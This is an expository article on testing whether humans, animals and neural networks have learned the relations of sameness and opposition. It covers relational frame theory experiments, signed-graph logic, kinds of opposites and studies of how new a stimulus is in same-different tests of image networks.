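# Testing whether a machine learner has acquired the relations of sameness and opposition

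## What a test of sameness and opposition asks of a learner

Tests of sameness and opposition check whether a learner can respond to how two items relate, whatever the items are. The learner may be a child, a student, a bee, a neural network or a language model. Psychologists devised most of the procedures, and machine-learning researchers later adopted some of them. In any of these tests, a learner can give the right answer without having learned the relation, because it remembers the answer from training or because something else in the task reveals it. Researchers therefore have to work out what a correct answer on a new item shows about how the learner reached it.

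### One test in full

Roche, Linehan and colleagues (2004), in *The Unfolding of the Relational Operant*, ran a compact version of such a test with nineteen undergraduates. Each trial showed a row of symbols at the top of a computer screen, a nonsense syllable such as ZID or MEL (the sample) in the middle, and three more nonsense syllables (the comparisons) along the bottom. The participant pressed a key to choose one of the comparisons, a format psychologists call matching-to-sample. The row of symbols was the contextual cue, which signalled which relation to apply. Six exclamation marks meant SAME, and six question marks meant OPPOSITE. Participants had learned these meanings in an earlier phase with shaded squares.

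Researchers label the syllables with letters and numbers. In training the sample was always A1. When the comparisons were B1, B2 and a filler, N1, the correct choice was B1 under SAME and B2 under OPPOSITE. When they were C1, C2 and a second filler, N2, it was C1 under SAME and C2 under OPPOSITE. The fillers were wrong under both cues. After every choice the screen showed "Correct" or "Wrong". A block had forty trials, ten of each task, and a participant moved on after making no more than one error in the last twenty-four.

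By then the participant had learned that A1 is the same as B1 and C1, and opposite to B2 and C2. These four are trained relations, meaning that the learner received feedback on them or was told the answer. The five items and the links between them make up a stimulus network (the term is unrelated to neural networks).

Then the feedback stopped. The B items now appeared as samples for the first time, with C1, C2 and N2 as the comparisons. No B item had ever shared a screen with a C item. Stewart, Dymond and Roche give the expected answers in *Analysis of Apparent Demonstrations of Responding in Accordance with Relational Frames*. B1 and C1 are the same, since both are the same as A1. B2 and C2 are also the same, since both are opposite to A1. B1 is opposite to C2, and B2 is opposite to C1, because in each pair one item is the same as A1 and the other is opposite to it.

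These four answers are derived relations, which follow from trained relations without being trained themselves. The lack of feedback after each choice matters because a response that needs explicit training no longer counts as derived, as Gilmore, Barnes-Holmes and Sivaraman (2024) point out in *A Modern Collaborative Behavior Analytic Approach to Incidental Naming*. Each test question came up ten times in a block, so if the word "Correct" had followed the first choice of C2 for B2, the other nine presentations could have measured memory.

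Derivation comes in two forms. In mutual entailment, the learner reverses a single relation, deriving B1 to A1 from A1 to B1. In combinatorial entailment, it derives the relation between two items, such as B1 and C1, from their separate relations to a third, A1. On the usual account, combinatorial entailment includes mutual entailment, because to get from B1 to C1 the learner has to reverse the trained relation from A1 to B1 and then combine it with the trained relation from A1 to C1. Five items give twenty ordered pairs. Training covers four, which leaves sixteen relations to derive, four by mutual and twelve by combinatorial entailment. Roche and colleagues tested four of the twelve.

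Besides guiding which items a learner chooses, a relation can change how the learner responds to one item because the related item has gained a meaning or consequence. This is called transformation of function. *Reconstructing RFT through the Lens of the Interbehavioral Field* (Barnes-Holmes, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who hears that A tastes very sweet and that B is its opposite in taste, and so expects B to be sour without having tried it. The A1 network can be extended to test for this effect. In *Modeling arbitrarily applicable relational responding with the non-axiomatic reasoning system*, Johansson (2025) describes a test in which a reasoning program first learns to clap for B1 and wave for B2, and then meets C1 and C2 under each cue. If the actions transfer through the relations, the program should clap for C1 under SAME. Johansson worked this out on paper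 from the program's inference rules and did not run the test.

### What memory alone would produce

If a learner has memorized the training trials perfectly and done nothing more, its score depends on what it stored. It may have stored whole trials, each a combination of cue, sample and correct choice. Or it may have ignored the sample, which never changed during training, and stored only the cue and the correct choice.

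| Test trial | Correct choice | Memory of whole trials | Memory of cue and choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAME, sample B1 | C1 | No entry, guesses | C1 (right) |
| SAME, sample B2 | C2 | No entry, guesses | C1 (wrong) |
| OPPOSITE, sample B1 | C2 | No entry, guesses | C2 (right) |
| OPPOSITE, sample B2 | C1 | No entry, guesses | C2 (wrong) |

The learner that memorized whole trials has four entries, all with A1 as the sample. None of them fits, so it guesses among three comparisons and gets about 13 out of 40 correct. If it also remembers that N2 never earned a "Correct" and avoids it, it guesses between two options and gets about 20. The learner that kept only cue and choice also scores 20, but it gets every B1 trial right and every B2 trial wrong. An overall score of 50% would hide that difference, so it is better to report each kind of trial separately.

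The B2 trials are the most important in this design because, when given SAME with B2, the learner has to choose C2, an item that had earned "Correct" only under OPPOSITE. A learner relying on memory of past rewards would tend to choose a different item.

Roche and colleagues applied the training criterion to the test, allowing at most one error in the last twenty-four trials. A student relying on either kind of memory would typically make at least twelve errors in those trials. Seven of the nineteen students met the criterion, one of them only after failing the first test and doing another round of training. All seven then repeated the procedure with new syllables and passed that test at the first attempt. Students could also drop out by failing the phase with the squares or by running past the two-hour limit, and the paper does not report how many of the other twelve dropped out for each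 reason, so seven out of nineteen should not be read as the share of adults who can derive opposites.

An associative benchmark is a program that only stores which pairs were rewarded. Running it through the same trials shows how well a learner could do by storage alone. If a learner scores higher than the benchmark, storage alone cannot explain its answers, but it may still be using another shortcut, meaning any rule other than the intended relation that gives correct answers. For instance, critics of this procedure argue that people could reach some of the answers by exclusion, ruling out the other options without knowing how the chosen item relates to the sample. Stewart and colleagues reject this interpretation.

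### Physical and arbitrary relations

In the phase with squares, which came before the syllables, the comparisons were, for example, three squares with light, moderate and heavy shading. If the sample was a light square, the correct choice was the light square under SAME and the heavy one under OPPOSITE. The method goes back to Steele and Hayes (1991), in *Stimulus equivalence and arbitrarily applicable relational responding*. In the SAME context, they rewarded the choice of an identical comparison. In the OPPOSITE context, they rewarded the choice of the comparison that differed most from the sample on the relevant physical dimension.

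A match between two squares is a physical relation, which anyone can check by looking at them. Opposition between two nonsense syllables is arbitrary, and an experimenter could swap them without anything looking odd. The relation holds only because training set it up, much as a word refers to a thing only by convention.

A test of a physical relation can use items the learner has never seen, because two new shapes still either match or don't. It should use new items because the learner may have memorised the training images. Roche and colleagues followed this reasoning with the squares and similar figures. To pass, a student had to answer all eight trials correctly on two problem sets that had not appeared in the training just completed.

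An arbitrary relation can't be tested in the same way, because a syllable that the learner has never met has no relation to anything, so no choice can be correct. The test must instead combine familiar items in new ways, such as by pairing B2 with C2 for the first time. An experimenter can also use a new set of syllables, but must first train the basic relations again. Resemblance between items is under study in the physical test, but it must be avoided in the arbitrary test, where any resemblance between B1 and C1 would give away the answer.

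Success on one kind of test is little evidence of success on the other. A program that compares two images pixel by pixel would recognize identical shapes perfectly but would have no basis for answering the syllable questions. A program that stores the four trained facts as text and applies a rule for combining them could answer every syllable question and still be unable to tell whether two squares match.

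In the behavioural experiments, a cue connects the two kinds of relation. People learn its meaning from items whose physical relation they can see, then apply it to items with no such visible relation. Plazas (2025), in *Is Reference a Relation of Equivalence or Sameness?*, notes that researchers often train the SAME cue on items that look alike, although the theory uses it to explain relations between items that do not. The standard design includes this physical training, but it may not be needed. Modenesi and Debert (2026), in *Derived asymmetric and transitive relations using the go/no‐go procedure with compound stimuli*, used red and blue backgrounds as cues. All four participants who had the physical training derived the untrained relations, and so did all three participants in a second experiment that left it out. The groups were tiny and the relations were not sameness and opposition.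 Still, the result is a reason not to infer what a cue means to a learner from correct choices among arbitrary items alone.

### Where the tests come from

The physical tests grew out of work with animals. In 1983 the psychologist David Premack sorted the tasks given to primates into three classes, which *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024) later adapted for neural networks. In Premack's matching-to-sample, the animal picks the comparison item that looks like the sample. In a same-different task, it judges whether two items match. In relational match-to-sample, it matches a pair or group of items to another that has different items but the same relation among them. For example, two circles go with two squares, not with a circle and a triangle. Fewer species pass the same-different task than matching-to-sample, and fewer still pass relational match-to-sample, where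 the correct option need not share any feature with the sample.

Research on arbitrary relations began separately, with an attempt to teach reading. Murray Sidman taught a young man with an intellectual disability to match 20 spoken words to pictures and to written words. As Plazas recounts, the man could then match the pictures to the written words and vice versa, 40 relations that nobody had taught him. Sidman called this stimulus equivalence. In the early 1980s Sidman and Tailby gave it formal tests borrowed from mathematics. The learner must match an item to itself (reflexivity), reverse a trained match (symmetry) and link two items through a third (transitivity). Adults and typically developing children pass reliably. Children without language skills and nonhuman animals generally do not, although some animals have shown symmetry or transitivity after long explicit training.

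Equivalence covers only sameness. Steven Hayes and colleagues developed relational frame theory, which extended the approach to opposition, difference, comparison and other relations. Sidman held that derived answers about equivalence arise directly from the reward arrangements of training, whereas Hayes and colleagues held that relating things is itself a learned skill. On their account, a child acquires this skill over many examples of, say, "same" and "opposite" until the pattern carries over to untaught items. Steele and Hayes were the first to show that cues trained on physical relations could later produce several different patterns of derived relations among arbitrary items.

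Machine learning research has mostly taken up the physical side. In 2011, *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* tested how well people and learning programs could sort artificial images by how their parts were arranged. Some of its 23 problems depended on whether two shapes were the same, and these proved to be the hard ones for convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) found that the networks handled spatial relations but had difficulty with sameness, and that they relied on rote memorisation where they did solve same-different tasks. In June 2021, Quanta Magazine's *Same or Different?* still described sameness and difference as concepts that AI systems seemed unable to generalise.

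*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (Gupta, Rane and colleagues, 2025) overturned that verdict by taking the kind of small network that had failed before and changing only the training algorithm, to meta-learning. Meta-learning searches for starting weights from which the network can learn each of many related tasks quickly. Networks trained the ordinary way on ten families of shapes mostly stayed at chance. After meta-learning on the same data, a six-layer network scored about 95% or better on most families that the researchers had held out of training, though it did less well on arrows, lines and scrambled figures. The earlier failures were therefore due at least as much to how the networks had been trained as to what they could represent.

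There is less research on arbitrary relations in machines. *Examining Reject Relations in Stimulus Equivalence Simulations* (2025) argues that neural networks can master the trained pairs of a matching-to-sample task without readily forming the derived relations, because they tend to learn from the items' features.

Researchers have now given Premack's relational task to vision-language models, which take both images and text. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two example images under a made-up name and asked which of two further images should get the same name. One option kept the pattern of the examples with new objects, and the other reused the old objects but broke the pattern. When answering directly, GPT-5.4-mini chose the shared pattern 32% of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it every time. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning,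 GPT-5.4-mini chose it 83% of the time. Minegishi and colleagues say these figures measure preference, since either option is a reasonable way to extend a new word. They also said the choices could not explain why a model made them, and then examined the internal workings of models with public weights.

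## How opposition differs from difference

In the A1 network, B2 and C2 are the same because both are opposite to A1. This inference would fail if the second cue had meant DIFFERENT, because two people who both differ in nationality from a third may or may not have the same nationality. Opposition therefore supports an inference that difference does not, and a learner that has learned only difference hasn't learned the relation under test.

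### Signs and parity

Sameness and difference require only that values can be told apart. Two items are the same on some dimension if they have the same value on it, and different if they don't. Opposition also requires a rule that pairs each value with another value. In the smallest case, each item has a sign, either +1 or −1. Two items are the same if the product of their signs is +1 and opposite if it is −1.

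In the A1 network, A1, B1 and C1 can take +1, while B2 and C2 take −1. The product for B2 and C2 is (−1) × (−1) = +1, so they are the same. Swapping every sign would leave all the products unchanged. That suits nonsense syllables, which are neither positive nor negative.

Mutual entailment follows because multiplication gives the same result in either order: if X is opposite to Y, then Y is opposite to X. Difference is also symmetrical, unlike "greater than", so Smith and Hayes (2022) are mistaken when they write in *An Open-Source Relational Network Derivation Script in R* that equivalence is the only symmetrical relation.

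For combinatorial entailment, suppose the learner knows how X relates to Y and how Y relates to Z. These relations are the products s(X) × s(Y) and s(Y) × s(Z), where s(X) is the sign of X. Multiplying them gives s(X) × s(Z), the relation between X and Z, because s(Y) appears twice and its square is always 1. The four possible cases make up the composition table.

| X to Y | Y to Z | X to Z |
|---|---|---|
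| Same | Same | Same |
| Same | Opposite | Opposite |
| Opposite | Same | Opposite |
| Opposite | Opposite | Same |

In longer chains, each "opposite" likewise flips the sign and each "same" leaves it unchanged, so an even number of opposites gives "same" and an odd number gives "opposite" (the parity rule). For example, if P is opposite to Q, Q is the same as R, and R is opposite to S, the chain contains two opposites, so P and S are the same. If P is +1, then Q and R are −1 and S is +1. If Q is instead opposite to R, the chain contains three opposites, so P is opposite to S. A learner that answered "opposite" whenever the chain contained an opposite would get the second chain right and the first wrong.

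### How few links fix a whole network

Mathematicians call this structure a balanced signed graph. A graph is a set of points joined by lines, and in a signed graph each line is positive or negative. Cartwright and Harary (1956), in *Structural Balance*, used signed graphs to generalise the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory of liking and disliking, in which liking what one's enemy dislikes, for example, is a balanced state. They called a signed graph balanced if the signs of the lines in every cycle, a route that returns to its starting point, have a positive product.

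A signed graph is balanced if, for any two points, all paths between them have the same sign. Equivalently, the points split into two groups, with only positive lines inside each group and only negative lines between them. One group contains the items with sign +1, and the other contains the items with sign −1. Harary proved the two-group result in 1953, as Chen (2024) notes in *Eigenpairs of adjacency matrices of balanced signed graphs*.

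Test designers can use this as a consistency check. Suppose an experimenter trains X as opposite to Y, Y as opposite to Z, and Z as opposite to X. The cycle has three negative lines, and no choice of signs for X, Y and Z fits it. Training without cycles can't contradict itself in this way. Cartwright and Harary call a graph without cycles "vacuously" balanced.

Joining n items without a cycle takes n − 1 links. One path then runs between any two items, and the product along that path gives their relation, so n − 1 trained links fix all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With five items, four links fix ten pairs, six of which never appeared in training. (The earlier figure of sixteen derived relations counts each direction separately.) With twenty items, nineteen links fix 190 pairs. If one link is missing, the network falls into two pieces. Reversing the sign of every item in one piece would fit the training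 just as well, so a question about two items in different pieces has no correct answer.

Smith and Hayes wrote a program that carries out derivations of this kind for sameness, "greater than" and "less than". Given two sameness statements that link three items, it lists all the relations among them. When the premises don't settle a relation, it returns "indeterminate". For example, if a potato and an apple are both greater than a lemon, nothing follows about which of the two is greater.

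### Different from different

Knowing that one thing differs from another often doesn't tell us what it is like, either. The *distinction* entry in the online material on relational frame theory from the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science, the theory's professional society, gives the example of water that is not warm. The water could be ice cold or boiling. If two items each differ from a third, we can't infer how they relate to each other beyond that shared difference.

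Two items that are both opposite to a third must be the same, but two items that both differ from a third may or may not be the same. Suppose X is red, Y is blue and Z is not blue. If red, blue and green are the only colours, Z may be red, like X, or green. With k equally likely values, Z can have any of the k − 1 values other than Y's, and only one of them matches X. The chance that X and Z are the same is therefore 1/(k − 1), which is one half with three values and one ninth with ten. With many values, the best guess is that X and Z differ.

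Negative lines in signed graphs have been read both as opposition and as difference. A later textbook chapter, also called *Structural Balance*, describes how Davis relaxed the rules in 1967 so that a network could split into more than two hostile groups. Three people from three rival groups can all dislike one another, which the original theory counts as unbalanced. In Davis's version, a negative line means only that two people belong to different groups, so it works like difference.

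Cartwright and Harary had already complained that psychologists were confusing complements with opposites. Not liking is the complement of liking and disliking is its opposite, but researchers marked both with a minus sign. Cartwright and Harary reanalysed an experiment in which Jordan had asked people to rate the unpleasantness of 64 imagined situations. Each situation had three parties, linked by liking, disliking, some bond or no bond. Jordan counted "no bond" as negative, and under that classification the balanced situations had an average unpleasantness rating of 46 and the unbalanced ones 57.

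When Cartwright and Harary treated "no bond" as a missing line, 37 of the situations no longer contained a cycle. The averages for the other 27 moved further apart, to 39 and 66. The 37 are more informative because Jordan had classed 18 of them as balanced and 19 as unbalanced, but both sets averaged 51, as one would expect if people did not take "no bond" to be the opposite of a bond. Cartwright and Harary warned that this was not a strict test, since participants may have filled in relationships that the descriptions left out.

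When items can take only two values, +1 and −1, difference and opposition hold for exactly the same pairs, because an item that isn't +1 must be −1. If A differs from B and B differs from C, then A and C have the same value, just as they would if each pair were opposite. A learner that has acquired difference, and has learned that there are only two classes, will therefore give the same answer on every pair as one that has acquired opposition. More trials or new items won't separate the two relations as long as every item belongs to one of the two classes.

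The five linked items in the A1 network fall into two classes. The fillers add a third option on the screen, and feedback teaches the participant not to choose them under OPPOSITE, but training does not place them on a scale. The shaded squares in the earlier phase do include a third value on a scale. When the sample is light, the moderate and heavy squares both differ from it, but only the heavy one earns "Correct" under OPPOSITE. Most of what distinguishes OPPOSITE from DIFFERENT in that experiment therefore comes from the squares.

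### A scale with three values

The smallest scale that separates the relations has the values 1, 2 and 3, with the opposite of v defined as 4 − v.

| Value of the sample | Same | Different | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 or 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 |

If the sample is 1 and the comparisons are 2 and 3, both are correct under DIFFERENT but only 3 is correct under OPPOSITE. A learner that treats the two cues alike has no basis for choosing 3 over 2, so over many trials it should choose each about half the time. Experimenters have also used a three-value scale with people.

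The parity rule still holds, because 4 − (4 − v) = v. But "same" and "opposite" no longer cover every pair, since 1 and 2 are neither. They also no longer exclude each other, since 2 is its own opposite and two items with the value 2 are therefore both the same and opposite. The contradictory triangle from earlier now has a solution, because X, Y and Z are all opposite to one another if all three have the value 2.

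Calling a middle value its own opposite is strange in ordinary English. Hardly anyone would call a medium shirt the opposite of another medium shirt. An experimenter could declare that the middle value has no opposite, but then some questions would have no answer. Using an even number of values seems simpler. On a scale from 1 to 4, with the opposite of v defined as 5 − v, the opposite of 2 is 3 and no value is its own opposite. A learner can still show that it distinguishes opposition from difference, because 1 differs from 2 but is not its opposite.

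Relational frame theory defines opposition much as the formula does. According to the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's *opposition* entry, opposites lie at equal distances from a reference point along a dimension, so cool is the opposite of warm, and cold of hot. The entry doesn't cover the reference point itself, which is at distance zero and so could only be its own opposite.

The standard training with physical items doesn't quite teach this definition. Steele and Hayes rewarded the comparison that differed most from the sample. With a light sample and three shades, the most different square is also the mirror image across the midpoint. On a scale of cold, cool, tepid, warm and hot, the two rules give different answers for cool. Its mirror image is warm, but the value furthest from it is hot. The "furthest" rule also isn't symmetrical, because it takes cool to hot but hot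 to cold, so the opposite of an opposite is no longer always the original value. A learner trained only on samples from the two ends could have acquired either rule, and a tester would need samples from between the ends and the middle to find out which.

In *The middle of the road*, Bianchi, Burro and colleagues (2013) tested how people see the middle between two extremes. They showed 43 adults series of 23 pictures that ran from one extreme to the other, such as a flag at successive heights on a mountain. On separate occasions, the participants rated how far each picture showed "at the top", "at the bottom" and "neither". They consistently saw some pictures as neither, and in most cases took no longer to recognise the middle than the ends. This suggests that they did not identify the middle by ruling out each end in turn.

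The size of the middle depended on the pair of opposites. In the classification that Bianchi and colleagues set out to test, complete–incomplete has no middle and inside–outside has a single point. The middle covers about a third of the range for large–small and about two thirds for full–empty. A later eye-tracking and drawing study, *Identification of opposites and intermediates by eye and by hand* (Bianchi, Burro and Savardi, 2017), also found that the middle was neither pole "but an entity in its own right". These results support giving the middle its own value, but they don't show that people regard it as its own opposite. The formula also assumes that the ends and the middle always lie on one continuous line. *From opposites to dimensions* (Bianchi, 2009) argues that people's experience of spatial opposites gives reason to doubt this.

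### What people perceive as opposite

The formulas assume a single dimension, but real objects have many. Psychologists who study how people perceive opposites argue that an object and its opposite differ on one dimension, or very few, and are alike on the rest.

In *Oppositeness in Visually Perceived Forms*, Bianchi and Savardi asked 50 children aged five to seven and 50 university students to draw the opposite of each of 16 simple figures. The figures were squares and rectangles that varied in shape, orientation, surface (dotted or empty) and size. The children changed a single property in 599 of their 800 drawings, and the adults in 351 of their 800. Most of the remaining drawings changed two properties, and only two of the children's and eight of the adults' changed all four. The children usually turned the figure, which was also the adults' most common single change.

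People treated the two directions of a change differently. Adults emptied 59% of the dotted figures but filled in only 22% of the empty ones, and the children showed a similar bias. Although the formal relation is symmetrical, a tester who uses pictures can't assume that a pair works equally well in both directions.

Drawing shows which changes come to mind first, but Bianchi and Burro (2023), in *The Perception of Similarity, Difference and Opposition*, studied how people judge pairs they are shown. In the first study, 187 participants rated pairs of figures from 0 to 10 for similarity, difference and opposition separately. Each pair had an angular figure pointing upwards and a version of it that was rounded, enlarged, laid on its side or turned upside down, or that combined several of these changes. In the second study, 130 other participants saw two altered figures at a time and chose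 the one that was more similar, different or opposite to the original.

Similarity and difference had an almost perfect negative correlation, −0.98 in both studies. Opposition didn't closely follow either one. Its correlation with difference was 0.57 in the first study and 0.45 in the second, and neither was statistically significant. But with only eleven kinds of altered figure, even a moderately strong correlation could miss significance, so the result doesn't show that opposition and difference are independent.

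The ratings of particular changes are better evidence. A figure that was enlarged and upside down scored about three points higher for "opposite" than for "different", while one that was enlarged and rounded scored about three points higher for "different" than for "opposite". Changing the direction a figure points thus tends to make it look opposite, while changing its outline tends to make it look different.

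When a figure was turned upside down and not otherwise changed, people rated the pair less than one point higher for opposition than an identical pair, and still rated it as much more similar than opposite. They gave the highest opposition ratings to figures that were upside down and also larger, rounder or both. This counts somewhat against the idea that opposites share everything but one property. Together, the two studies suggest that people look for a reversal on some salient dimension, and that further changes can strengthen the impression of opposition. However, all the figures had a clear direction, and Bianchi and Burro note that squares or changes of colour might give different results.

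Opposition is more than extreme dissimilarity. A learner that compared items only by overall resemblance might do well at telling same from different and still treat an upside-down arrow as a near match for an upright one.

Participants gave pairs of identical figures an average opposition rating of 2.8 out of 10. When asked why, they said that one figure was on the left and the other on the right. This incidental finding matters for anyone who lays out pictures on a screen.

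### Kinds of opposite in language

Linguists distinguish several kinds of opposite, and not all of them follow the sign rule. Complementary opposites, such as complete and incomplete, have no middle, so denying one means asserting the other. They therefore behave like the two-value case, in which opposition and difference are the same relation.

Gradable opposites, such as hot and cold, are the ends of a scale. Water that isn't hot isn't necessarily cold, so two temperatures can differ without being opposites. But composition works only if everyone agrees how finely to divide the scale. The Association's entry on opposition concludes that cold and freezing are the same because each is the opposite of hot. That follows if "cold" and "freezing" are two names for one value. On a finer scale they are different temperatures, and by the entry's rule of equal distances, hot can't be the opposite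 of both.

Converse opposites, such as parent and child or above and below, describe one relationship from two sides. If Ann is Ben's parent, Ben is Ann's child. Reversing the statement changes the word, whereas "X is opposite to Y" keeps the same word when reversed. The items have no fixed sign, since Ben may be Ann's child and also Cara's parent. If Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Cara's parent, then Ann is Cara's grandparent, which can't be worked out from whether the number of opposites is odd or even.

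## What makes a test stimulus new

A test of physical sameness needs new items, and a trivial change to a training item is not enough. Suppose a network has learned to judge whether two coloured shapes match, and one training image paired a red square with a blue circle. Moving both shapes slightly to the left produces an image the network has never processed, but the shapes and the right answer are the same as in training. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, avoided this problem by confining all placements of the same two objects to either the training images or the test images.

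### Degrees of novelty

A test pair can be new in four ways besides a change of position, and each rules out a different explanation of a correct answer.

| What is new | Example | What success rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The combination of familiar items | Two red squares, when red squares had appeared only beside other shapes | A stored list of pairs and their answers | Recognising each familiar item and comparing the labels |
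| The item, from the training distribution | A polygon that the training program could have drawn but didn't | Memory of particular items | A comparison that works only on images of that kind |
| A feature value | Two green shapes, when no training shape was green | A comparison tied to the trained values | A comparison of some other feature, such as outline |
| The domain | Photographs, after training on polygons | A comparison tied to the look of the training items | A cue that both domains share, such as how varied the display looks overall |

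Without further training, a test of an arbitrary relation can use only new combinations. The other three degrees apply to physical relations.

A network can fail on stimuli that are only slightly new. *Not-So-CLEVR* (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018) trained a relation network, a design that compares every part of an image with every other part, to classify two items in an image as the same or different. Each item was a square or a circle in one of six colours, and each of the twelve training sets left out one of the twelve colour–shape combinations. One set, for example, included cyan circles and green squares but no cyan squares. Accuracy rose to around 90% on the training images but stayed at chance on images with the missing combination, even though its colour and shape had each appeared in training.

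The order of the table is only a rough guide to difficulty. Photographs look very different from coloured geometric shapes, but a network that compares colours can handle both. The same network will fail on two black outlines, because their colours match even when their shapes differ. A new stimulus is most informative when it removes the feature a shortcut would depend on.

Researchers can learn more by scoring each degree of novelty separately. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026), which studies models that match images to descriptions, reports separate scores for single objects in new positions, familiar pairs in new arrangements, and pairs of object types that never appeared in the two-object training images. A single average would not show that a model had succeeded on the first two and failed on the last.

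### Equality between random vectors

The surest way to rule out memory of items is to use entirely different items in training and test. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) used vectors, or lists of random numbers, as items. The network received two vectors and had to classify them as identical or different. It trained on pairs from one vocabulary of vectors, half of the form (a, a) and half of the form (a, b). The test pairs had the same two forms but came from a disjoint vocabulary, meaning one that shared no vectors with the first.

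The network had one hidden layer:

h = ReLU([a; b]W + c)

y = softmax(hV + d)

Here [a; b] is the two vectors joined end to end, W and V are tables of weights, and c and d are constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the final two numbers into probabilities for the two answers. Training adjusts W, V, c and d.

Geiger and colleagues show that such a network can represent equality by giving weights that compute it. For vectors of two numbers, four hidden units compute a₁ − b₁, a₂ − b₂, b₁ − a₁ and b₂ − a₂. ReLU sets the negative results to zero, so the four units add up to |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|, the total distance between the vectors. If a is (0.3, −0.5) and b is (0.1, 0.2), the total is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. The network passes 0.9 and 0 to softmax, which gives probabilities of about 0.71 and 0.29. Identical vectors have a total of zero and give 0.5 and 0.5, so a first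 probability above 0.5 means "different". None of these weights depends on a particular vector, so they work equally well on vectors the network has never received.

Whether training would find such a solution was a separate question. With vectors of ten numbers and 100 hidden units, the networks rose above chance almost immediately and came close to perfect accuracy on the new vocabulary after more than 1,000 training examples. These figures come from the best of many training settings, so they show what this kind of network can achieve rather than how it typically performs. But memorising the training pairs can't explain the result, because none of the test vectors appeared in them.

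How new a test item is to a network depends heavily on how items are encoded. In a "one-hot" code, each item has its own input unit, which is 1 for that item and 0 for all others. The standard training algorithm changes a weight in proportion to the input it carries, so the weights from a unit that is always 0 during training keep their random starting values. When a new item switches that unit on, the output is unpredictable. If the units stand for properties instead, such as "red" and "circle", the network can handle a new combination of trained properties but not a property absent from training. If items are random vectors, every unit is active for every item, so training adjusts all the weights.

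This resolved part of an old argument. Around 2000, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus claimed that standard networks could not learn a general solution even to identity. Geiger and colleagues agree about codes in which each unit stands for one item or property, but show that the claim is false for other codes.

In the second experiment, the network had to continue sequences of the form ABA with items from a new vocabulary. A standard language model would never produce those items, because it picks its next output from a fixed list and gets no feedback on items outside the training data. Geiger and colleagues instead had the network predict a vector and took the nearest item in either vocabulary as its answer. With that change, the network could learn the pattern from correct examples alone.

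The same kind of random process generated the training and test vocabularies, so the test vectors were new items from the training distribution. Two random vectors of ten numbers are rarely close to each other, so a network that answered "same" to any roughly similar pair would pass. Adding pairs that differ in a single number would reveal such a network. The network also received its two items separately, so it never had to find them in a picture.

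### Image size and the 2018 failure

When the stimuli are images, finding the items to compare is a large part of the problem. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* explains that a network judging sameness has to describe each object and then decide from how the two descriptions relate. An ordinary image classifier can use the descriptions directly.

Kim and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned the rule should perform equally well however much the images varied, while one that had memorised examples would do worse as variety increased. They generated images with small squares of random two-tone pixels on a blank background. They used each image in two tasks, one to judge whether two squares were identical and the other to judge whether the squares lay side by side or one above the other. Because both tasks used the same images, any difference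 in difficulty had to come from the rule.

Kim and colleagues trained ten copies of a convolutional network on 20 million images for each setting. The copies learned the arrangement task immediately in every setting. On the same-different task, more than half of them never rose above chance when the images were larger than 60 by 60 pixels. They called this decline the straining effect. Networks with more filters or twice as many convolutional layers showed the same trend.

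Enlarging the items made no visible difference. A square of 3 by 3 two-tone pixels has 512 possible patterns and one of 7 by 7 has about 563 trillion, so the networks can't have been memorising patterns. Kim and colleagues suggest that they learned "subtraction templates", filters that subtract one region of the image from another. Each template works for any pair of items but only for one relative position, and a larger image has more relative positions. On this account, the networks could handle new items but had trouble with new arrangements, which people hardly notice.

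To check this, Kim and colleagues gave each item its own channel, in a design called a Siamese network. The straining effect almost disappeared, and the network learned within 5 million examples at every image size. Both experiments measured accuracy on freshly generated training images, so they show how easily a network learns the relation, not how far that learning transfers.

The difficulty of learning soon turned out to depend on the network's depth. *Not-So-CLEVR* had also tested networks of up to six convolutional layers on the 23 problems of the 2011 visual test. When Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) re-examined the claim in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, a 50-layer network, ResNet-50, learned the same-different problems. According to *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning*,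 ResNets exceed 99% accuracy on the basic problem, while the shallower AlexNet stays at chance.

### Test images that look unlike the training images

Those high scores came from tests on new shapes drawn by the same program as the training shapes. In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) kept the rule the same but changed the look of the images. They trained ResNets, pretrained on photographs, on 28,000 images, each showing two irregular outlines. They then tested them on new outlines and on nine other families of images, including regular polygons, filled shapes, coloured outlines and arrows.

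The networks were scored by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen "same" image gets a higher "same" score than a randomly chosen "different" image. Chance is 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is fairer than accuracy to a network whose scores all drift up or down on unfamiliar images.

The best ResNet-50 scored above 0.9 on new outlines from the training program and above 0.8 on irregular, regular and open polygons, which look much like them. It scored below 0.7 on coloured outlines, filled shapes, arrows and a family of angular lines. Drawing the polygons in a random colour does not change the relation, but it lowered the network's score to the range that Puebla and Bowers class as poor.

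To test whether the networks could process the unfamiliar images at all, Puebla and Bowers trained them on two tasks at once, judging sameness and judging the relative position of the two shapes. After training on all ten families, the networks judged relative position almost perfectly in four further families. On sameness they scored acceptably (0.7 to 0.8) for rectangles but poorly for straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. Separating the objects into two channels, as Kim and colleagues had done, helped with connected squares but did not give reliable transfer to every family.

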